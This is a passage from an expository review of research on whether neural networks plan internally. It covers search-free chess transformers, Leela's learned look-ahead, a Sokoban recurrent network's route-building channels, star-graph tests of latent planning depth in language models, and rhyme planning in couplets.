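In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to replace search with a transformer. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move to produce 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken one processor about 24 years.

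They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. Each network takes a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. It never generates the positions that would follow. The largest network has 270 million parameters and 16 layers.

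On Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required finding every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training, so the network hadn't simply stored the answers.

The results of a tournament between programs are less encouraging. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, each played both with 400 simulations per move and with the value network alone.

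| Player | Search while playing | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer is 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting used to train it, so it would score about 9% in a match between them. Search adds 440 points to Leela's value network and 478 to AlphaZero's. These comparisons are rough because the programs differ in size, training and input, but in each case the network alone is much weaker than the program that searches.

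Against other programs on Lichess, the transformer's rating was 2299, about 600 points lower than against humans. Ratings from the two groups of players may not compare well. Humans also tend to resign lost games, while programs play on. A chess master who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than humans do.

The network has another weakness when it plays on from a winning position. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced win the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so the network's scores don't show which winning move makes progress. Because the network also has no memory of its previous moves, it may switch between winning plans until it spoils the win. To avoid this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's choice whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation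 agreed. The play behind the ratings therefore involved some search, but only when the game was practically won.

The network also can't detect a coming draw by repetition, because its input contains the current position and almost nothing of the game's history. A network that received the history could learn to avoid repetitions, so this limitation isn't evidence about search itself.

Larger networks played better, but the gains were modest at the top end. Going from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points, with a margin of error of about 15 on each rating. If every further doubling added 40 points, matching the teacher would take about ten doublings, or a network roughly a thousand times larger, though this is a crude extrapolation from two networks. A better design can also improve play. Leela's newer ChessFormer networks, also from 2024, beat Ruoss and colleagues' transformers at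 a comparable size and with less computation because their design is adapted to chess.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count fixed. If the network had learned to search across its layers, extra layers might have let it search further. Puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with 2 layers to 81.3% with 16, then slipped to 79.5% with 32. The deeper networks also had narrower layers, so this result doesn't rule out internal search. "Without search" means only that no outside program expanded a tree, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

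### How much training replaces a search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, directly measured the trade-off between training and search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks ranged from a single neuron to 8 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the 9×9 board, he took networks from different stages of training and had them play with search trees ranging from 1 node, where the network plays without search, to 512 nodes.

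Ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much during play, for the same playing strength. Cutting the search by a factor of *k* therefore takes about *k* to the power of 0.85 times as much training computation. Replacing Jones's standard 64-node search with the network alone would take about 34 times as much, and replacing a 512-node search would take about 200 times as much.

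Jones had expected extra training to replace much less search than it did, because search at play time seemed to need so little compute. He suggests that search needs less because it only has to find a good answer for one position, while training has to find good answers for the whole range of positions. As with any amortised optimisation, the extra training is worthwhile if the network will play a very large number of moves.

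Hex on a small board is a favourable case for replacing search with training. Jones's best programs matched perfect play, so extra training could bring a network almost to the maximum possible strength. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that in Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength depended much less steeply on training computation than in Jones's data. The cause could be the games or the design of the networks, since Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider and the later experiments kept depth constant. Those experiments didn't measure how much training can replace a given amount of search, but if extra training adds less strength, replacing search will probably take more of it.

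Distilling search into a network works best when the search is strong and the network will face positions like those it trained on. In chess, a distilled network can play well without search, but the last few hundred rating points are hard to gain. Search keeps its advantage when one precise line decides the game, or when the program has to play a winning position through to the end.

There is only weak evidence that search also has an advantage in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on a few mazes in a simplified Pacman game and tested them on new kinds of maze. Search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with an exact simulator helped more, but the scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes. The search relied on the same learned values and priors as the network, and these didn't carry over to the new mazes.

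The successful networks here all learned from search, either their own or Stockfish's. Dropping search from play moves the computation into training, as the third account describes. Ordinary language-model training lacks a comparable training signal, because human text seldom gives a value for each alternative its writers rejected. In an early chess comparison, a small network trained on value estimates for all legal moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, while one trained only on Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7%, mainly because there were far more estimates to learn from.

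## Whether networks that play games run a planning loop inside

A chess network that plays without a search program might still plan in its activations. The clearest case of such planning is a much smaller network that plays Sokoban and has no built-in planner or world model.

### A network that does better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have an 8×8 playing area and four boxes. On boards of unlimited size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning in general.

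*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same shape as the board, with 32 channels per layer and one number per square in each channel. A layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the 3×3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The best version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. This gives the network nine layers of sequential computation per move, and its memory carries over to the next move.

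They trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and compared it with other networks, including some with a built-in planning algorithm. The table shows the results after a billion steps of training.

| Network | Planning structure in the design | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| Large ResNet, a standard image-processing design | None | 96% |
| I2A | Forward simulation with a learned model | 84% |
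| ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN | Search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Dynamic programming, as in the distance sweeps | 56% |

A general-purpose network can beat networks with a built-in planner, as these scores show. But the scores compare particular designs, so we can't conclude from them that trees or sweeps are a bad idea.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should handle new layouts, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. Their DRC network did all three, and it solved considerably more levels when they made it wait before its first move. But by this definition, a network that had only learned to imitate a planner would also be planning.

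Repeating the same layers wasn't essential for high scores. A version with nine separate layers and one tick learned more slowly at first but eventually scored about as well. A version with one layer and nine ticks did worse, perhaps because it had far fewer weights.

### What happens during the wait

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI trained their own DRC(3,3) network, with 1.29 million parameters. Six waiting steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more waiting steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

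Waiting seems to help by preventing premature moves. In levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait, which could block the rest of the solution.

The search for a plan inside the network used probes that were trained to read, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box from there. The probes could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. During the waiting steps, the plan they read became longer and more accurate.

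They also edited the activations to make the probe read a different direction. The agent then pushed the box in that direction 49.3% of the time. In many of the failures, the push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any one of them as a success, the rate rose to 82.5%.

The network had also learned to give itself more time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1 points. Most of these circles started within the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the network then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circling itself therefore seems to matter less than the computation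 done during it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) independently reached similar conclusions with another DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used one probe to predict the agent's future movements and another to predict the boxes'. Each probe's input was a single square's activations, which limited its ability to compute a plan itself. When they gave the network five waiting steps, or 15 extra ticks, the plan became more accurate over that time.

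"Accurate" here means the plan matched what the agent later did. A network that was settling on a bad plan would show the same rise in accuracy, so the probes alone don't prove that the plans were getting better. Combined with the higher success rate, though, the probe results suggest that they were. In snapshots from early in training, the ability to benefit from waiting appeared together with plans that the probes could read.

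Bush and colleagues' interventions changed whole routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They then altered the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent, or a box, towards the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered, and it pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time for the agent's route and 4% to 32% of the time for a box's route.

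### How the plan grows from both ends

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights.

They could read the plan without a probe. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 represent future movement, and many of these stand for a single direction. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and others cover steps 10 to 50, so the network can plan to push one box right from a square soon and another box down from the same square later.

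Erasing what the 59 movement channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen movement channels cut it by 41.3%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% achieved with the earlier probe.

The network builds a route in four ways:

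- **Starting.** It activates movement channels next to boxes and targets.
- **Extending.** It lengthens each piece of the route by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so it usually turns only when it can't go straight.
- **Pruning.** Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it.
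- **Choosing.** Different directions at the same square suppress each other until the strongest one wins.

Suppose a box has to move right along a corridor from square 1 to square 7. The finished plan has "push right" active at squares 1 to 6. The network starts with squares 1 and 6, adds 2 and 5, then adds 3 and 4, and the two halves meet. This takes two steps after the start, whereas extending from one end only would take five. The real network can extend a plan faster than one square per tick because it has similar channels in several layers.

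In one level, the network built a route backwards from the target. The route went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the junction and weakened this route. The network then extended the other branch, which turned at the junction and led to the box. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the network kept a route that ran through the wall.

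They repeated this intervention at places in 512 levels where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative activation. It kept the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and in 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative activations also have other uses. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main parts.

The rules also explain a failure on larger boards. On long zigzag levels, the activations faded before the two halves of the route could meet, and the network failed on every board of 16×16 or larger, however long it ran. Multiplying the weights that update its memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25. Larger multipliers could leave the network stuck on a wrong route.

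Much remains unexplained, including what causes the network to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### An objective or a set of rules

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, which is Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues more cautiously describe the competing activations as "sort of a value function". The comparison has some merit, because positive activation spreads from the targets and negative activation from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger direction. In the star graph, distances similarly spread from the target and were used to choose between branches.

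However, the activations don't measure the length of a route. Every step reduces the reward, so a proper value would be lower for a longer route. The researchers tested this by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network took the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter was two. In ordinary play, the network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner.

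The network's preference for short routes therefore comes from how fast its plans grow, and it doesn't seem to calculate a value for each plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of such values and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later work did find competing routes side by side, but the choice between them depends on local activation strength, and nobody has found a score for a complete plan.

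This is planning by the broad definition, because the network computes where pushes lead and uses the result to act. The network is less clearly an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an explicitly represented objective. It explicitly represents the targets, but not the quantity it is supposed to be optimising. The distance sweeps come closer to meeting this definition, since each number in them is at least an estimate of the remaining distance.

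The process doesn't look much like gradient descent. Nobody has identified a loss whose gradient determines the updates. The network can also erase a route and build another, whereas the gradient planner at the wall could only make small changes to its plan.

The network marks routes on one map of the board and extends many of them at once. An ordinary tree search for Sokoban would instead branch over arrangements of the whole board, and an open 8×8 board allows about 38 million arrangements of four boxes and an agent. Bush and colleagues compare the network's method to a parallel search from both ends. Among the methods described so far, it is closest to the distance sweeps, with a second sweep that starts from the boxes.

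### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela's policy network, which proposes moves, is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and each square can use information from every other. It has no ticks and no repeated layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a single forward pass of this network, without the usual tree search.

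"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. Each puzzle has one winning line, with at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should affect its choice of first move.

They tested this with activation patching, running the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move. They then reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move became less probable, that square had held information the network needed.

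In layer 10, replacing the activations at the follow-up's destination cut the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, the average was 0.55. (The first move's destination and the altered square don't count as "other" here, since both should matter in any case.)

One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. Setting the single attention weight between those two squares to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe also predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy.

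The evidence applies to selected positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The square of the reply also mattered much less than the square of the follow-up move, which is surprising if the network works through the line move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been obvious.

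Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for longer lines and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, though the probe's accuracy at the seventh was low. How much a later move mattered depended strongly on the type of position, including whether checkmate was near and whether pieces moved to the same squares. He also reports that the network considers alternative lines, because disturbing the squares of one often made it switch to the other.

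The same head in layer 12 also mattered for the fifth and seventh moves. This suggests that the network handles several future moves partly in parallel, unlike a loop that advances one move per layer.

### Layers that find the right move and lose it

If the layers act as an improvement loop, the network's preferred move should get better from one layer to the next. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this by reading out a move after each layer, as if the later layers added nothing. They then had these truncated networks play each other, with each network always choosing its top-ranked move.

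| Last layer used (counting from 0) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, input only | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14, the full network | 2,268 |

Playing strength rose with depth, but mostly in the last few layers. In the middle layers, the ranking of moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The network was about equally decisive at every layer, so it wasn't gradually becoming surer of one answer. In one puzzle, its preference went from queen moves to captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

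This is evidence against a loop that steadily refines one candidate move, but weaker evidence against a loop of sweeps. In the star graph, B1 moved ahead only at the second sweep, when the information from the far end arrived. Leela's strength starts to climb steeply at layer 12, which contains the head that moves information back from future moves. That timing is consistent with a loop of sweeps, but it doesn't show that the head causes the climb.

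More surprisingly, the network often found the right move in an intermediate layer but then chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 difficult puzzles where this happened, and the same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. In 87.3% of those 8,648 puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe could predict the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% in solved puzzles, and patching its destination square still affected the winning move's probability. The late layers seemed to favour safer play. When the researchers altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of change raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%,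 but also caused some new mistakes.

The training objective doesn't explain the error. Leela's policy network learns to match the visit counts of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the visits on average. The preference for safety probably helped in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was wrong. Leela's final move therefore depends on both look-ahead and learned habits, and the habits can override the look-ahead.

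### How the two networks do on the four tests

| Test for an inner optimisation loop | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate plan is present | Yes, whole routes | Partly, a few future moves in some positions |
| Something scores it against a goal | Partly, through local competition | Not shown |
| Successive steps improve it | Yes, overall | On average, but late layers can discard a solution |
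| Changing it changes behaviour as predicted | Yes, for routes | Partly |

The fourth test is less complete than the table suggests. The star graph version changes the goal inside the network and checks that the plan changes to match. The Sokoban experiments mostly changed the plan directly. Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to changing the goal when they tried to edit which target came next, but this changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases. The probe for the next target was also fairly inaccurate, so this may not have been a fair test.

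In Leela, most interventions damaged information about the winning line and made the winning move less likely. This shows that the information matters, but it is weaker evidence than making the network carry out a plan the researchers chose. Nobody has shown that Leela compares complete lines by their outcomes within a forward pass. It may instead use learned rules for common tactical patterns, some of which involve future moves.

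### Why language models may be different

Sokoban suits this kind of planning unusually well. The DRC's memory has one position for each square, so every part of a plan has a natural place in it, and a rule for extending a route works the same way everywhere on the board. The chessboard provides a similar layout for Leela. A language model writing a story or a program has no fixed board and no short list of possible moves, so researchers don't know in advance where a plan would be or what it would look like.

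The DRC is also recurrent, so waiting gives it more steps to extend a route, whereas a standard language model's forward pass has a fixed number of steps. Recurrence may not be necessary for storing a plan, since Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues also report evidence of plans in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. But a network without recurrence can't keep extending the plan for as long as a difficult level requires.

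These networks were also trained differently from language models. The FAR.AI network played one game for two billion steps, and it could lose the reward for finishing a level by making a hasty push. Leela learned from the results of a tree search. A language model's basic training rewards it only for predicting text. Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, which is closer to the Sokoban setting. But those models can write out their reasoning, so they have less need to keep a long plan in their activations.

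## How many steps ahead a language model plans in one forward pass

Researchers can design path-finding puzzles that require a known amount of planning, which is hard to determine for a given piece of text. In one such puzzle, the star graph, branch length sets the look-ahead depth, the number of future steps a model has to work out before it can choose the first one correctly. If the model has to answer immediately, without written reasoning, it must do all of that work in a single forward pass.

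### Early results that seemed to conflict

In 2024 Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that standard training failed to teach transformers to write out a whole path through a star graph. The transformers learned to continue a path from its first node, but chose that first node no better than chance.

Part of the reason is that training allows a shortcut. During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. To predict B2 after B1, the network only has to look up the edge that leads on from B1, so only the first node requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

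Other small transformers did learn to plan. Also in 2024, Jannik Brinkmann and co-workers found that one used backward chaining to find paths through binary trees. It started at the goal and climbed one level of the tree per layer, like working back from B3 in the star graph.

In 2025 Abulhair Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers that searched graphs almost perfectly at look-ahead depths of at least 15. For each node, the activations stored a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer expanded a node's set by adding the sets of the nodes already in it, so the search distance could double with each layer. The training data mixed easy and hard graphs, so a network could first learn to search a short way ahead and then extend the method.

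### Training at a single depth

Xu and colleagues removed both the shortcut and the easy graphs. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and asked it for only the first node of the path, so it had no partial path to continue and got no credit for a partly correct calculation. They started with three-step graphs and increased the depth until training failed, restarting from the original model each time.

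They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Guessing is easier when there are fewer branches, so they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here *k* is the number of branches. A model that guesses among the source's neighbours scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. With three branches, an accuracy of two thirds gives a skill of 0.5.

| Model | What it learned from | Greatest depth above chance |
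|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 graphs, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the five language models in the middle of the table. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its hidden reasoning and put solved examples in its input.

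Larger models handled extra branches much better than extra depth. The small transformer failed on three-step graphs with ten branches. Qwen 2.5-7B, which has thousands of times as many parameters, solved those graphs perfectly but still failed at four steps. Fine-tuned GPT-4o solved a three-step graph with ten branches and 31 nodes but failed on a six-step graph with two branches and only 13 nodes, so the size of the graph wasn't the obstacle.

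The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gave it chance accuracy. Then either its accuracy jumped to near-perfect or it began to memorise its training graphs. Increasing its depth from 8 layers to 16 or 32 didn't let it plan more than three steps ahead, and neither did adding width or attention heads.

In successful runs with three or more branches, attention concentrated on the correct path. Earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the source, which suggests backward chaining. Attention showed no clear pattern with only two branches, perhaps because a network can check one branch and infer the answer by elimination.

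### What the depth figures measure

Xu and colleagues define a model's latent planning capacity as the greatest depth at which it beats guessing. To reach a given capacity, a model only has to do significantly better than chance at that depth on one of the five branch counts, so it may still be unreliable there. On 100 graphs with ten branches, 26 correct answers are enough, while guessing would give about 10. GPT-5.4's average skill with examples was 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, so its accuracy was already falling before its limit of seven.

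The threshold can also miss some ability. Without examples, GPT-5.4 had an average skill of 0.19 at six steps. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure because no single branch count passed their test, which has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. But the model's skill was positive on all five branch counts, and guessing would be extremely unlikely to produce these five results together.

The fine-tuned models had uneven results at five steps. Qwen 3-32B solved graphs with four or five branches almost perfectly but was at chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o failed only with four branches. The failures don't match the difficulty of the graphs, so chance events in training probably affect whether a model finds the method. The figure of five for these models means that at least one training run succeeded.

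GPT-4o's limit is especially uncertain because it learned from only 100 graphs. Xu and colleagues accept that more data might help but doubt it would help much, because the models fell from near-perfect accuracy to guessing when the depth rose by one step. More data also didn't remove the open models' limits.

GPT-5.4's seven-step result isn't directly comparable with the other results either. Its earlier training may have included path-finding at many depths, so the test doesn't show that it discovered a seven-step method from answers alone. Xu and colleagues use the figure as a stand-in because prompting and fine-tuning gave roughly similar limits in the models where they could try both.

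### Finding a method and carrying it out

The models could carry out more steps than they could learn from scratch. Qwen 3-32B, fine-tuned only on five-step graphs, still beat chance on eight-step graphs, even though it performed at chance when trained directly on six-step graphs. The reported limit for GPT-4o is inconsistent: Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the headline result, but also write that it got four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

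This supports their distinction between discovering a strategy and executing it. On a six-step graph, a model gets useful feedback only if it performs the whole chain correctly, which is very unlikely before it has found the method. Once it has learned the repeated step on shorter graphs, it can apply that step a few more times. Mixed training like Saparov's makes the strategy easier to discover because the network can extend what works at one depth to the next.

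When Qwen 2.5-7B failed on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors named a node on the correct branch, like answering B2 instead of B1 in the three-branch example. The model had apparently started from the target and stopped too soon.

Xu and colleagues also taught the method explicitly by training language models to write the route backwards from the target. After about 20 training updates, the models solved 20-step graphs almost perfectly. The training examples spelled out every step, so the models did not discover the method themselves, but the result shows that the puzzle is easy for a model that knows the method and can write down intermediate results.

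They then gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training examples, so that it had to do more of the work internally. It learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single forward pass, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. It failed at seven steps, and with three or more branches it still couldn't get beyond three steps. This training therefore raised the limit, but the small network also had trouble executing the method on larger graphs.

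The number of layers alone doesn't explain these limits. Qwen 3-32B has 64 layers, or eight for each step it planned. Some of those layers must decode the shuffled list of edges, and one backward step may need several layers. Even so, a network that doubled the number of steps covered at each layer would plan much further ahead.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove how far such doubling could go. They construct a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, that can check for the target up to

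1 + 2^(k−3)

steps ahead. The first two layers collect the immediate neighbours of each node, each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the range, and the last one chooses a move. Five layers can look 5 steps ahead, and eight layers can look 33 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also had eight layers and discovered a three-step method.

Unlike a standard language model, Ma and Sojoudi's construction lets every position use information from later positions. Its vectors also have to grow with the number of nodes, and Ma and Sojoudi set its weights by hand. They prove that training can produce a search method, but only for a two-layer network with a fixed first layer and carefully chosen examples. That network writes out each move of a depth-first search, so the proof doesn't show that training can produce the exponential look-ahead.

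### Training that looks beyond the next token

Changing the training objective can make the method much easier for a network to learn. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several future tokens at once, with a separate output for each. At run time they used only the next-token output, so the network generated text as usual.

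The experiments used star graphs with two paths of five nodes each, which is a look-ahead depth of four in Xu and colleagues' terms if the source counts as one of the five. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy at 50%, regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples.

Multi-token training weakens the Clever Hans cheat, because the network has to predict some nodes before it has seen the ones that lead to them. To test whether this explained the whole improvement, Huang and colleagues used binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and following the last edge is never enough. Next-token training began to work on these trees, but multi-token training still did better in most settings.

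They explain the rest of the advantage with a proof about a very small two-layer network that has to find the middle node of a path from source to middle to end. The output for the second token must predict the end node, and it reads directly from the first layer. This trains the first layer to locate the end node even before the second layer has learned anything. The second layer then only has to find the node with an edge to the end node. With next-token training, both layers have to learn together from a single signal.

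The proof covers a path so short that Xu and colleagues would exclude it, because a model could solve it by pattern matching. But Huang and colleagues found similar backward attention in an eight-layer network on five-node paths, which makes the explanation more convincing for longer paths.

The benefit varied greatly between tasks. On 3-SAT, where the network has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

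DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024, was trained with a form of multi-token prediction, so limits measured on models trained only to predict the next token may not hold for every language model. None of these studies tested whether multi-token prediction increases the look-ahead depth of a large model.

### Planning a rhyme

Star graphs measure planning depth precisely, but people seldom ask a language model to solve one without writing out intermediate steps. Rhyming couplets are a more natural test, because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first line, and the words before it have to lead up to it.

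In 2025 Jack Lindsey and co-workers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended its second line with "like a starving rabbit". At the line break before that line, its activations already contained representations of both "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the model end the line with a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", by inserting its representation.

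The change to the middle of the line matters as much as the change to its end, because Hanna and Ameisen require both as evidence of planning. They call the effect on the final word forward planning and the effect on the words before it backward planning. If the model had written the same line up to its last word and then picked a rhyme, it would have been improvising.

The Anthropic study examined one model, which outsiders can't inspect, and drew its evidence from a small number of examples. Later researchers looked for the same behaviour in open models, and their results appear to conflict.

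### Rhyme information that a model may not use

*Where's the Plan?* tested 14 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could detect information about the coming rhyme at the line break, and did so better in larger models. The rhyme came on average about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes predicting a word eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency, so the rhyme probes weren't just detecting information that every text contains.

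The next experiment tested whether the models used that information by replacing the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the second line to the other rhyme in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models. In most of those 13, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme much more often, but this had little effect in the two smallest Qwen 3 models.

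In most models, the probe found information at the line break that had little effect on the output. The simplest explanation is that these models attend to the rhyme word itself when they need it. But Gemma-3-27B copies the information to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads, and reads it from there. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is imprecise (the range is roughly 48% to 78%), but the other models scored far lower.

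Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported planning much more broadly, in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations at one position. To change an "-ick" rhyme to an "-ain" rhyme, they averaged the activations over many first lines with each ending, subtracted the "-ick" average from the "-ain" average, and added 1.5 times the difference.

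When the first line of a couplet ended in "brick", Gemma2-9B wrote a second line in which a building endured "every trick". When the model was steered towards a different ending, the building endured "sun and rain". The words "sun and" prepare for "rain", so the new goal had affected more than the last word.

They measured this kind of preparation by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. If the earlier words in the second line lead up to the rhyme, the model should produce it more often than chance. All the models did, and lines written under steering generally led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

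Even so, this test may count some things as planning that aren't. First lines that end in "-ight" words may often be about the night. A second line on the same subject would then be likely to use "light" whether or not the model had planned it. A steering vector made from those first lines could carry the subject as well as the sound.

### Stricter tests

Hanna and Ameisen require stronger evidence of backward planning. They identified features, which are components of a model's activations that respond to one concept, and changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters often then produced the new rhyme. The success rate reached about 40%, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes in the largest model.

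They then compared the original second line with the one written under steering, removing the last word from each. With steering still on, the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the new words than after the old ones, so the new words didn't seem to prepare for the new ending. Steering may have been strong enough to hide a small benefit from the new words, so the result is better evidence against strong backward planning than against backward planning of any strength.

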